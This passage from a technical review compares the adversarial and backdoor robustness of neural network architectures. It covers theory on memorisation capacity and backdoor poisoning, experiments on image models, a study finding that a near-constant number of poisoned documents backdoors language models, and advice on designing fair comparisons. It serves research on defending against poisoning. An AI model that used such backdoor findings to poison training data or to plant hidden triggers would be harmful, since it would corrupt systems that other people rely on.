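The choice of attack also changes the ranking. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.09, KANICE was the most robust of the three on CIFAR-10, with 56.22% accuracy. Under PGD at 8/255, about a third of that budget, its accuracy was 37.32%. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the one-step attack overstated KANICE's robust accuracy at 0.09 by at least 18.9 points. Alter and colleagues' large fully connected KAN shows the same pattern on MNIST, with 37.83% accuracy under the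 one-step attack and 1.64% under PGD at the same budget.

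## Do network size and gradients also affect comparisons of backdoor robustness?

A backdoor attacker needs the network to learn a second rule that assigns triggered inputs to the target class, while still performing its normal task. Spare capacity should make this easier. Larger networks of the same family usually resisted adversarial attacks better, so greater size might improve adversarial robustness but reduce backdoor robustness. A large network could then do badly in a backdoor comparison regardless of its architecture.

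### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) develops a theory of backdoor attacks for problems with two classes. A learner has a set H of possible rules and picks one that makes the fewest errors on its training data. One member of H, the true rule, labels every input correctly. The attacker takes inputs from outside the target class, adds a trigger that leaves their true class unchanged, and mixes them into the training data with the target label.

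The memorization capacity of H is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that rules in H can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary data with probability 1. Each set gets one of the two labels, so three sets have eight possible assignments, and H must contain such a rule for each.

Manoj and Blum prove two theorems, in which the sets must consist of triggered inputs from outside the target class:

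- If the memorization capacity is at least 1, some trigger works. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attack succeeds on at least a share 1 − ε of triggered inputs, provided that the number of poisoned examples is of order (V + log(1/δ))/ε. Here V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that rules in H can label in every possible way.
- If the memorization capacity is zero, no attack can meet the attacker's goal.

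The theorems assume that the two classes are roughly balanced and that the learner only minimises training error. The attacker's goal also requires some rule in H to fit the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly.

In a linear example, inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, and the learner uses rules of the form sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). In ordinary data, x₁ lies between 1 and 2 for the positive class and between −2 and −1 for the negative class, while x₂ is always zero. The true rule is sign(x₁). The trigger sets x₂ to 1, and the attacker wants the learned rule to classify triggered negative inputs as positive.

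The rule sign(x₁ + 3x₂) agrees with the true rule on ordinary data, where 3x₂ is zero. On a triggered negative input, the sum is at least −2 + 3 = 1, so this rule gives a positive label, while the true rule gives a negative one. H can therefore label the triggered set either way without changing its labels on ordinary data, so its memorization capacity is at least 1.

### Why memorization capacity is not parameter count

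Now suppose ordinary data fill the whole square from −2 to 2 in both features, and the true rule is still sign(x₁). The rule sign(x₁ + 3x₂) misclassifies about 42% of ordinary inputs, and any nonzero weight on x₂ causes some errors. The memorization capacity is zero, even though the rules still have two weights.

Manoj and Blum prove general versions of both cases. If the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and the attacker may add any fixed pattern, linear rules have a memorization capacity of at least d − s. If the data fill a convex region of the space, the capacity is zero. So a linear rule with 10 weights has a capacity of at least 6 when the data occupy four dimensions, while one with 1,000 weights has zero capacity when the data fill a convex region of the 1,000-dimensional space.

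Another of their examples shows how a harder task leaves a learner less capacity for memorization. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true rule changes sign s times over this interval, and the learner may use rules with up to d sign changes. The memorization capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With d fixed at 10, this lower bound is 4 if the true rule changes sign twice and 1 if it changes sign eight times.

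The VC dimension is an upper limit on memorization capacity, so a more flexible network can have a higher memorization capacity but does not necessarily have one. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees the attack succeeds also depends on the VC dimension, and a larger VC dimension may make more examples necessary. The theory therefore does not imply that a bigger network always needs fewer poisoned examples.

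The theorems are also of little use for ranking networks by backdoor robustness, because they distinguish only between a capacity of zero and a capacity of one or more. An image classifier that can memorise a few odd pictures presumably has a capacity of at least one. If so, every network in a typical comparison is vulnerable in principle, and differences in attack success depend on which rule training finds.

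### What happens when only the size changes

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, varied the size of models like CLIP, which learn from captioned images to place each picture near its caption in a shared space. Measuring attack success precisely would have required too many training runs, so they used a backdoor z-score. It compares the distance between two images containing the backdoor trigger with the distance between two ordinary images, relative to the normal spread.

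Each setting had eight trained models. The attack never succeeded on a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. With 30 million, it was between 5.1 and 5.9 in every run.

For the 5-million-parameter models, the score was high in some runs and close to zero in others under the same attack. A researcher who compared architectures near such a threshold by training one network of each could easily get a large difference by luck.

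Spare capacity may not fully explain the effect of size. The larger models were also more accurate, and a model too small to learn its normal task well may also be too small to learn the trigger.

Carlini and Terzis also kept the model fixed and changed the amount of training data. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked about as well on a dataset of 3 million images as on one of 50,000, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the attack weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million images. These results fit the theory of Manoj and Blum, in which the number of poisoned examples that is enough to guarantee success does not depend on the number of clean ones.

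Language models show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to a similar degree. The paper concludes that the number of poisoned documents required does not grow with model size.

But the training data grew along with the models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), because each model received the amount of text considered optimal for its size. Perhaps neither size nor the amount of clean text matters much in this range, or perhaps larger models learn more from each poisoned document, which offsets the dilution by clean text. Training several sizes on the same text would distinguish the two explanations.

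The results also don't contradict the threshold that Carlini and Terzis found. The smallest language model had 20 times as many parameters as their largest model, so all of the language models may have had more than enough parameters to learn a backdoor.

In one experiment, the larger network was harder to backdoor. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, tested two sizes of Vim, an image classifier built around a state space model. The state space model reads the patches of an image in sequence and carries a running summary from each patch to the next. The table gives the attack success rate on ImageNet, in per cent. Lee and colleagues designed the third attack for Vim.

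| Network | Parameters (millions) | BadNets | Blended | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-t | 7 | 99.16 | 86.41 | 97.89 |
| Vim-s | 26 | 82.35 | 82.76 | 70.50 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that more parameters make the network more robust to backdoors. However, both networks had already been trained on clean images and saw poisoned images only during a short fine-tuning stage, which lasted three epochs for Vim-t. Carlini and Terzis trained their models on poisoned data for 30 epochs. The Vim experiment may therefore measure how quickly a trained network changes rather than its capacity to learn a backdoor. If the larger Vim simply changed more slowly, its advantage would shrink with longer fine-tuning.

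### Can four architectures separate size from design?

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic study of backdoor triggers in image classification, concluded that large, high-capacity networks are more vulnerable, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues concluded. They trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks, using four architectures, three datasets and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. VGG-19 was the most vulnerable architecture in most cases and AlexNet the least, with ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet in between.

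The study used only one size of each architecture, so it cannot separate the effects of size and design. The ranking also doesn't follow parameter count. AlexNet resisted the attacks better than both ResNet-152, which has a similar number of weights (about 60 million), and GoogLeNet, which has roughly a tenth as many. Abad and colleagues base their explanation on VGG-19, which has the most neurons of the four networks.

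Total parameter count is also the wrong measure here because most of the weights were frozen. Abad and colleagues used pretrained networks and, in VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, trained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers. On CIFAR-10, the last layer of VGG-19 connects 4,096 units to 10 classes, so it has about 41,000 weights. When they froze AlexNet in the same way, the attack success rate was close to zero, so they retrained all three of its fully connected layers, one of which connects 4,096 units to another 4,096 and so has 16.8 million weights.

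AlexNet therefore had hundreds of times more weights available for learning the backdoor than VGG-19, and was still harder to backdoor. This is evidence against capacity as the explanation, at least if we measure capacity by trainable weights. Abad and colleagues doubt that AlexNet's smaller capacity is the whole reason. They suspect that the position of its dropout layers contributes, but say this needs more experiments.

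AlexNet's low accuracy also complicates the comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, it classified only 21.73% of clean images correctly, compared with 70% to 84% for the other networks. Since it learned so little of its main task, it may also have failed to learn the trigger.

The gaps between architectures also depended on the attack's settings. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, VGG-19 was clearly more vulnerable than ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, but the attack's success rates on those two approached its success rate on VGG-19 as the poisoning rate rose. Trigger size mattered even more. In one setting with 1% poisoning, enlarging the trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%. On MNIST, the success rate on AlexNet was around 10% with the smaller triggers and as high as 80% with the largest. If the test includes images of the target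 class, a 10% success rate on a ten-class dataset may mean there is no backdoor. A comparison at a single trigger size could therefore show a large gap between two architectures or almost none.

### Comparisons between small networks

Lee and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison by using small versions of four architectures. DeiT-t is a transformer. MambaOut-t uses the same kind of gated convolutional block as Vim-t but has no state space model, so Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to that component. The attack success rates below are averages over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, ten on the traffic sign dataset GTSRB and three on ImageNet. Clean accuracy is the accuracy of a network trained without poisoned data. All results are percentages.

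| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attack success | GTSRB: clean | GTSRB: attack success | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 12 | 94.90 | 91.51 | 97.22 | 80.48 | 69.75 | 91.22 |
| DeiT-t | not given | 90.95 | 62.34 | 94.10 | 63.42 | 70.07 | 95.71 |
| Vim-t | 7 | 86.19 | 71.14 | 91.27 | 61.45 | 77.29 | 94.48 |
| MambaOut-t | not given | 83.47 | 43.02 | 89.30 | 47.62 | 78.77 | 68.98 |

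Lee and colleagues give parameter counts only for Vim, so the 12 million for ResNet18 is the usual figure for that network. By that figure, ResNet18 is about 1.7 times as large as Vim-t. The other three networks share the label "tiny", which doesn't specify a parameter count. Vim-t also changes between datasets, from 24 layers of width 192 on ImageNet to 12 layers of width 256 on the small images. Since the number of weights in the layers grows roughly with depth times the square of width, the small-image version should be about 11% smaller.

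The networks differ in clean accuracy as well as size. On GTSRB, the four networks rank in the same order by clean accuracy as by attack success rate. They were trained from random weights, and those that learned the traffic signs less well may also have learned the triggers less well. This explanation does not fit MambaOut-t on ImageNet, where it had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest attack success rate.

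The most informative comparison is between Vim-t and MambaOut-t. MambaOut-t was harder to backdoor in 19 of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned MambaOut-t for ten epochs and Vim-t for three. The extra epochs exposed MambaOut-t to the trigger more, so they are unlikely to explain why attacks on it succeeded less often, though other fine-tuning settings may have differed.

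Even so, the gap may not come from the state space model, because the two networks also differ in layout. MambaOut builds on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, whereas Vim cuts the image into patches as a transformer does. Singh and colleagues found that a similar difference in layout affected robustness to adversarial attacks more than the choice between attention and convolution did. MambaOut-t also did not resist the third ImageNet attack, which succeeded on 98.32% of triggered images, compared with 97.89% for Vim-t.

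DeiT-t's nine-point average advantage on CIFAR-10 comes entirely from one attack, ISSBA, which uses a trigger that differs from image to image. ISSBA succeeded on 99.76% of triggered images with Vim-t and 1.40% with DeiT-t. Without it, the two networks' average success rates would be 68.28% and 68.43%, respectively. On GTSRB, with the same poisoning rate of 2%, ISSBA succeeded on 99.95% of triggered images with DeiT-t. Such a swing looks more like a threshold in training than a stable property of transformers, and it resembles what Carlini and Terzis saw in their 5-million-parameter models.

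### VGG-19 and residual connections

Wu and colleagues compared PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny under five attacks. Blended had about the same success rate on all three. BadNets was especially effective on VGG19-BN. VGG19-BN was generally the hardest to backdoor with the other three attacks, which alter each image differently.

Abad and colleagues also found VGG-19 very vulnerable to a simple patch, which they attributed to its capacity. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that capacity cannot be the full explanation. VGG19-BN was the easiest of three networks to backdoor with one trigger and the hardest with another, and parameter count alone can't explain this difference because it was the same in both cases.

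Wu and colleagues propose a different cause. They suggest that residual connections, which PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny have but VGG19-BN does not, may amplify the trigger's signal as it passes through the network. As evidence, they score each layer by its backdoor activation ratio. They take a set of images, half clean and half poisoned, find the ones that activate each neuron most, and calculate what share of those is poisoned. The layer's score is the highest share among its neurons. The scores tracked attack success across the three networks, and VGG19-BN's were sometimes very low.

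Because the score is a maximum, it tends to be higher in layers with more neurons. If the calculation used the top ten images, a neuron unaffected by the trigger would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score. In a layer of 512 such neurons, all independent, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 39%. Differences in width between architectures could therefore produce part of the pattern. Wu and colleagues call their observations preliminary. Removing the residual connections from one network would test the idea more directly, since a connection that only copies its input has no weights.

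### When only the last layer learns

Transformers do not have a consistent disadvantage either. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) tested six ImageNet networks with an attack whose poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The attack used 600 poisoned images (0.05% of the training set), and the results were averaged over ten random pairs of source and target classes.

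| Network | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 73.94 | 34.8 |
| ResNet18 | convolutional | 66.68 | 41.8 |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 71.58 | 55.0 |
| PatchConv | transformer | 80.00 | 38.4 |
| ViT-Base | transformer | 79.09 | 61.4 |
| CaiT | transformer | 85.30 | 83.9 |

The transformers range from 38.4% to 83.9%, so PatchConv is harder to backdoor than two of the three convolutional networks. Among the four networks whose sizes are well known, ViT-Base and VGG16, which have about 86 and 138 million weights, are more vulnerable than the two ResNets, which have about 12 and 25 million. But the larger ResNet is less vulnerable than the smaller one.

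As in the experiments of Abad and colleagues, total parameter count may be irrelevant here. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer. The frozen layers before it had learned their features from clean data, so they could not store a second rule. The attack success rate therefore depends on how easily the last layer can use existing features to separate triggered images from ordinary ones. That may well differ between architectures, but it also depends on how each network was first trained, and the six networks did not share a training history.

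### A small input gradient does not rule out a backdoor

Gradients matter for adversarial examples because they limit how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. A backdoor trigger does not have to be this small. A patch trigger covers few pixels but can change each of them by the full range, about 64 times the standard ImageNet limit of 4/255.

Suppose a network's margin is m on a clean image and −m′ after the trigger changes the image by a distance r. The margin's slope must then reach at least (m + m′)/r somewhere between the two images. If m and m′ are both 2, a trigger that changes the image by a distance of 20 requires a slope of only 0.2, while one that changes it by 0.5 requires a slope of 8. Limiting the slope everywhere therefore protects against triggers that change the image slightly, but very little against those that change it a lot.

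Manoj and Blum prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Let γ be the largest margin, measured as a distance, that any linear rule can achieve on the clean data. The learner looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ whose output is at least 1 for every positive example and at most −1 for every negative one. A trigger no longer than γ would have to move the output from −1 to 1, which requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted rule fits them all, and this failure shows that something is wrong with the data. For a linear rule, the length of the weight vector is the norm of the output's gradient, so in this case a limit on the gradient does block a backdoor.

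The limit has to hold between the clean image and the triggered one. The gradient at clean images can be small while the network is steep elsewhere, as a small change to the earlier linear example shows. Let the output be

f(x) = x₁ + 6 × max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

On ordinary data x₂ is zero and the extra ReLU unit is inactive, so f(x) = x₁ and the gradient has norm 1, as in a network without a backdoor. When the trigger sets x₂ to 1, the output rises by 3 and every negative input produces a positive output. Two architectures with equal gradient norms on clean images could therefore differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to backdoors.

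### Adversarial training may help or hurt

In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu reported a trade-off in which networks with more adversarial robustness tended to have less backdoor robustness. This suggests that small gradients do not protect networks against backdoors, since adversarial training greatly shrinks the loss gradient. A possible explanation for the trade-off is that adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase. A bold trigger survives such perturbations, so it remains a reliable clue to the label in the poisoned data, and the network may come to depend on it more.

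Manoj and Blum's theory suggests the opposite, but under stronger assumptions. They assume that the learner knows the full set of changes from which the attacker picks the trigger, and can find the rule with the lowest worst-case error over all those changes. They also assume that the worst-case problem has finite VC dimension. With enough data, the learner then either finds a rule that resists the backdoor or detects that the training set is corrupted.

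To be robust, a rule must give a clean image its true label under any permitted change, including the addition of the trigger, but the poisoned examples give the same triggered images the target label. No rule can satisfy both requirements, so the worst-case training error stays high. Manoj and Blum found on MNIST that this error rose with the share of poisoned images, and that networks with low worst-case training error also had low worst-case test error.

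The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the training perturbations include the trigger. Ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 doesn't cover a bright patch, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Adversarial training could reduce the danger from a trigger that fits within the perturbation budget. A claim that adversarially trained networks are easier or harder to backdoor therefore has to specify the trigger.

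Lee and colleagues say that they observed the trade-off in Vim-type networks, but their evidence is indirect and relies on comparisons with different baselines. They cite earlier work in which such networks resisted adversarial attacks better than transformers did, and their own finding that Vim is easier to backdoor than MambaOut. However, they describe Vim's backdoor robustness as comparable to that of transformers, so the comparison with transformers shows an adversarial advantage without a loss of backdoor robustness. They also attribute the adversarial advantage to the difficulty of estimating the gradient, which could be a sign of gradient masking.

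### Sensitive channels inside the network

The added unit in the toy network does not affect the gradient at clean images, but its weight of 6 makes it stand out inside the network. A defence called channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) uses the weights to estimate the Lipschitz constant of each channel in a convolutional layer, and removes the channels where it is unusually high. Wu and colleagues point out that CLP needs only the network, not any data. Applied to the toy network, it would remove the added unit and leave the correct rule, sign(x₁).

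To the extent that CLP removes backdoors while preserving clean accuracy, it is evidence that triggers act through particular sensitive channels. This sensitivity may not show up in an average input gradient. BadNets produced an unusually sharp loss surface on poisoned images, and Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that its patch may create a path of strong activation through the network, with large Lipschitz constants in some layers.

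A backdoor can work without high sensitivity, though. If the trigger in the toy example set x₂ to 20, a unit computing 0.3 × max(0, x₂ − 10) would have the same effect on the output with one twentieth of the weight, and it would not look unusual. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the attack success rate after CLP rose with the poisoning rate for most attacks. They suggest that more poisoned data spreads the backdoor over more neurons, so removing them all reduces clean accuracy more. The results also depended heavily on the threshold for removing a channel, so a comparison of architectures after CLP would partly measure how well one threshold suited each of them.

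### Gradients during training

Parameter gradients, which determine how the weights change, are more directly connected to backdoors than input gradients are. Wu and colleagues recorded them while training a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under the Blended attack. Poisoned images had much larger gradient norms than clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tried, especially in the early epochs. The gradients of poisoned images also pointed in more similar directions, presumably because these images all push the network towards the same class. Both differences help explain why networks often learn a trigger before the normal task.

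The number of poisoned images also matters. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, even if each poisoned image had a gradient ten times as large as a clean image's, the poisoned images' gradient norms would total only about 1% of the clean images' total. Their influence could be greater than 1%, because gradients that point the same way add up, while those of clean images partly cancel. But Wu and colleagues found that at this rate there were too few poisoned images to dominate the changes to the weights.

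A large parameter gradient also partly reflects that the network has not yet learned an example. In the toy logistic network introduced earlier, the gradient contains the factor s, which shrinks as the network becomes confident of the given label. An architecture that learned the trigger quickly would soon have small gradients on poisoned images, while one that never learned it might keep large ones. Ranking architectures by their average gradient norm over a whole training run could therefore reverse their true order of backdoor robustness.

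The training recipe can change the pattern too. With BadNets, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, although the network eventually learned the backdoor. Wu and colleagues think random augmentation of the training images may have disrupted the small patch. If so, two architectures trained with different augmentation could differ in backdoor robustness for that reason alone.

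Wu and colleagues measured these gradients on a single architecture. The comparisons by Lee, Abad, Subramanya and their respective colleagues rank architectures by attack success but don't include the corresponding gradient norms. To find out whether an architecture resists backdoors because of its gradients, researchers would have to record both attack success and gradient norms for several architectures of equal size, trained on the same poisoned images. They would also need enough repeated runs to average out the all-or-nothing results near a threshold.

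## How should a fair comparison between two architectures be designed?

A fair comparison holds different factors equal depending on the question it is meant to answer. Someone choosing a classifier to deploy wants to know which finished network resists attack best within a limit on memory, speed or cost. The candidates may differ in size, pre-training and training recipe, because the user gets all of these together. To estimate the total effect of architecture, a researcher has to equalise the factors set before training, such as size, data, image resolution and tuning effort, but let gradient norms and clean accuracy vary. To find the mechanism behind that effect, the researcher also has to change the gradient norm deliberately and measure how robustness responds.

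A comparison meant to guide deployment should limit whichever resource the user will run short of. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, show that parameter count, computation and speed can rank the same networks differently. A 48-layer vision transformer was clearly more efficient than a shallower, wider one when they counted parameters or operations, but not necessarily when they measured speed, because hardware can do more of a wide network's work in parallel. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark for recognising handwritten Tamil characters, reports all three measures separately and states the one type of processor used to measure speed.

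### Controlling for size

The easiest control is to compare a single pair of networks with equal parameter counts. This was enough to show that unequal size did not explain the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. But networks with equal parameter counts can still differ in other ways. Dehghani and colleagues' figures illustrate this for versions of one transformer, ViT-B, that all take 224×224 images.

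| Patch size (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Computation (billions of operations) | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16×16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32×32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64×64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

With 8×8 patches, the network has 2% fewer parameters than with 32×32 patches but does almost 18 times as much computation. Patch size also had a large effect on robustness in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Dehghani and colleagues consider parameter count the most misleading of the common efficiency measures, and describe comparing capacity between architectures as an open research problem.

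Matching computation instead can leave one network too small. Dehghani and colleagues cite a comparison of language models in which matching computation shrank the baseline, BERT, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while the proposed network had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. If such a baseline does badly, the reason may be its size or lack of depth.

Researchers also have to say whether they matched the computation needed to train the networks or to run them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses 238 training runs to fit formulas for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to these formulas, the previous record-holding network was too large for the computation used to train it, and the researchers matched its robustness with 20% less training computation. The best size therefore depends on the amount of training computation, so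 the same size may not suit two architectures trained with different amounts.

Matching two networks in size means shrinking or enlarging at least one of them, which changes its shape. Peng and colleagues enlarged their 46-million-parameter design to about 104 million parameters in several ways. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 43.81% with extra width, 43.09% and 42.85% with two mixtures of extra depth and width, and 40.70% with larger filters. At 46 million parameters, extra depth had worked better than extra width, so the best way to enlarge a network can depend on its size.

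*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10. A deep wide residual network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 percentage points more robust than the shallower and wider WRN-28-20, which took about as long to train. With additional training data, the lead was 0.66 points. Both networks have an estimated 147 million parameters, based on scaling up the counts of smaller versions. A researcher who resizes only one of two architectures should try several shapes and report them all, since a poor choice of shape could create a gap of one to three points.

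Comparing architectures across a range of sizes gives more information than comparing a single pair of models. The researcher trains each architecture at four or five sizes and plots robust accuracy against parameter count, then against computation. The curves show whether an advantage persists, shrinks or reverses as networks grow, and how much larger one architecture has to be to match the other. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting against every available measure of efficiency. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and the researcher has to find a good shape and training recipe at each size. Some architectures may also fail to train at the ends of the range, as Liu and colleagues found when they tried to align sizes.

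Regression can use many more networks, including published ones. The analyst predicts robust accuracy from the logarithm of parameter count, the training recipe and the architecture family, and uses the last term to estimate the effect of architecture. This works only if the families overlap in size and recipe. If one research group trained all the transformers and another trained all the convolutional networks, regression cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the groups' training practices. The NAS-Bench-201 networks suit this method better than most collections because they include thousands of layouts trained with one recipe.

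If the architecture families do not overlap in size, the comparison depends on the curve the analyst assumes. In the scaling experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from 50.90% at 1.07 million parameters to 54.07% at 4.27 million. A straight line through those two results, with size on a logarithmic scale, would predict about 57.2% at 17 million, but the network reached 54.99%. An analyst who used that line to adjust for size would wrongly subtract about two points from the larger network's score.

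### Choosing a recipe for each architecture

Training both architectures with the same recipe can be unfair, because the recipe may suit only one of them. Peng and colleagues found that Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T had no robustness after training with the same fast adversarial method as a range of other networks. They suggest that the optimiser and learning rate were the cause, since such networks usually need AdamW and very small learning rates. Singh and colleagues later trained ConvNeXt-T to almost 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its earlier failure was not inherent to the architecture.

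Comparing networks trained with their own published recipes is also a problem, because the ranking can depend on who trained them. Peng and colleagues' table of published results includes a Swin-B with 38.61% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the adversarially trained Swin-B that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested had 56.16% at the same budget. Peng and colleagues' medium-sized RobArch, at 46.26%, is 7.7 points better than the first Swin-B but 9.9 points worse than the second.

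A comparison is more informative if it reports results with both a shared training recipe and separately tuned ones. *Robust Principles* (2023), a study of design rules for convolutional networks, includes both on ImageNet. Its redesigned networks led other convolutional networks and transformers by 4 to 9 points when all received the same fast training. Against transformers trained with recipes tuned for them, the redesigned networks were equally or somewhat more robust. The large lead under fast training was partly due to how poorly that method suited transformers.

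Researchers who tune each architecture separately must give each one the same number of attempts, because the best of many attempts is on average higher than the best of a few, even when the architectures are equally robust. Suppose that the robust accuracies from different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 5 settings will on average be 1.2 points above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.9 points above it. Two identical architectures would then differ by 0.7 points on average because one was tuned more. Researchers should also choose settings on images not used in the final test.

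Giving two architectures the same number of tuning attempts does not make up for one having been tuned more in the past. Dehghani and colleagues point out that popular methods receive more optimisation over time, so the default settings for ResNet-50 reflect years of other people's experiments. The range of settings searched also matters. MobileNets and EfficientNets, two families of compact convolutional networks, work well almost exclusively with the RMSProp optimiser, so a search that left it out would handicap them however long it ran.

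The search should also cover training length. In an example that Dehghani and colleagues reproduce, a large ResNet learned faster with a short schedule but reached a higher final accuracy with a long one. If researchers stopped both architectures early to save money, they could rank them by how fast they learn. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found some leading robust training techniques hard to reproduce exactly, which suggests that small changes in setup matter. A comparison should therefore come with its full code and settings.

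### Accuracy, resolution and repeated runs

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two networks differently. Suppose one network classifies 80% of clean images correctly and 48% under attack, while another classifies 60% and 42%. The first has higher robust accuracy, but the attack overturns 40% of its correct answers and only 30% of the other network's. This kind of success rate, which Adam and colleagues also used, counts only images the network classified correctly before the attack. The set of images therefore differs between networks, and a weak classifier's set may contain only easy ones.

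It is safest to report both clean and robust accuracy and, where possible, to plot one against the other as a curve for each architecture. Training with several perturbation budgets gives the points on the curve. If one architecture's curve lies above the other's throughout, the ranking does not depend on how much clean accuracy the user is willing to give up.

Both networks should receive images of the same resolution, with the attack budget measured in the original colour values. Comparing parameter counts will not detect a mismatch in resolution. Dehghani and colleagues note that moving a transformer from 224×224 to 384×384 images changes its computation substantially but leaves the count about the same. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient would rise by a factor of about 1.7 under the square-root rule for untrained networks. If one architecture works only at one resolution, researchers should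 test the other at that resolution too.

The evaluation also needs to include kinds of attack that were not used in training. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), an earlier version of the twenty-architecture study, Liu and colleagues conjecture that convolutional networks overfit the maximum-norm attacks they are trained on. Testing with Euclidean attacks as well would reveal such overfitting. The evaluation also needs to include the checks for gradient masking, because a masked network's score cannot be used in any comparison.

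Each architecture needs several training runs with different random seeds, as in the experiment by Adam and colleagues. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.57 points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. With eight runs each, the standard error is 0.35 points. Researchers should also report runs that collapse, because dropping them selects networks by their outcome, a kind of selection that Cinelli and colleagues list among the practices that bias an estimate.

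Testing both architectures on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Cinelli and colleagues explain that adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome can improve precision without introducing bias, and image difficulty is such a variable. With separate sets of 10,000 images and accuracies near 50%, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of images alone. If both networks are tested on the same 10,000 images and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the images, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

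### A worked example

In an invented example, architecture A has 40% robust accuracy at 22 million parameters and architecture B has 52% at 86 million. The researchers enlarge A, shrink B, and retrain the enlarged A with a gradient penalty that lowers its gradient norm to B's. They tune both architectures equally, and tests with stronger attacks show no sign of gradient masking.

| Architecture | 22 million | 86 million | 86 million, A's norm lowered to B's |
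|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 48% | 51% |
| B | 45% | 52% | – |

Enlarging A adds 8 points, so size accounts for 8 of the 12 points in the original comparison. The remaining 4 points are B's advantage at 86 million parameters. At 22 million, B's advantage is 5 points, so someone who shrank B instead of enlarging A would attribute 7 of the 12 points to size. Both splits are valid. They differ because the effect of architecture depends slightly on size, so it is better to report both figures than to average them.

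The gradient penalty raises A from 48% to 51%, which leaves B ahead by only one point at equal gradient norms. Three of the four remaining points are therefore consistent with an effect through gradients. The full four-point advantage is still real for anyone who trains both architectures in the usual way at 86 million parameters. If B's layout produces the smaller gradients, the penalty experiment shows how the layout helps, because the penalty gives A the small gradients that B has without one.

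If an architecture improves robustness by lowering the gradient, matching networks on gradient norm removes that benefit from the comparison. The same problem would arise in testing a vaccine that prevents flu by producing antibodies, an example mentioned in Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010). If vaccinated people caught flu as often as unvaccinated people with equal antibody levels, this would not mean the vaccine was useless, because matching the groups on antibodies would have removed the benefit it provides.

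The experiment would undermine the claim for B's architecture if B's small gradients came from something else. For example, the researchers may have trained B with weight decay and A without it. The three-point difference would then be due to the training recipe, and training both architectures with the same weight decay would reveal this. For someone choosing a network to deploy, the result also suggests training B with a penalty. A reaches 51% with the penalty, so it should be compared with B trained the same way, which might score more than 52%.

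### Measuring gradients and setting them

Researchers can report gradient norms, as Adam and colleagues advise, without changing the comparison. A useful measure for each image is the norm of the margin gradient divided by the margin, where the norm is ℓ1 for maximum-norm attacks. Researchers should compute this ratio on images that both networks classify correctly and report its distribution, because a few images with very small margins can dominate an average.

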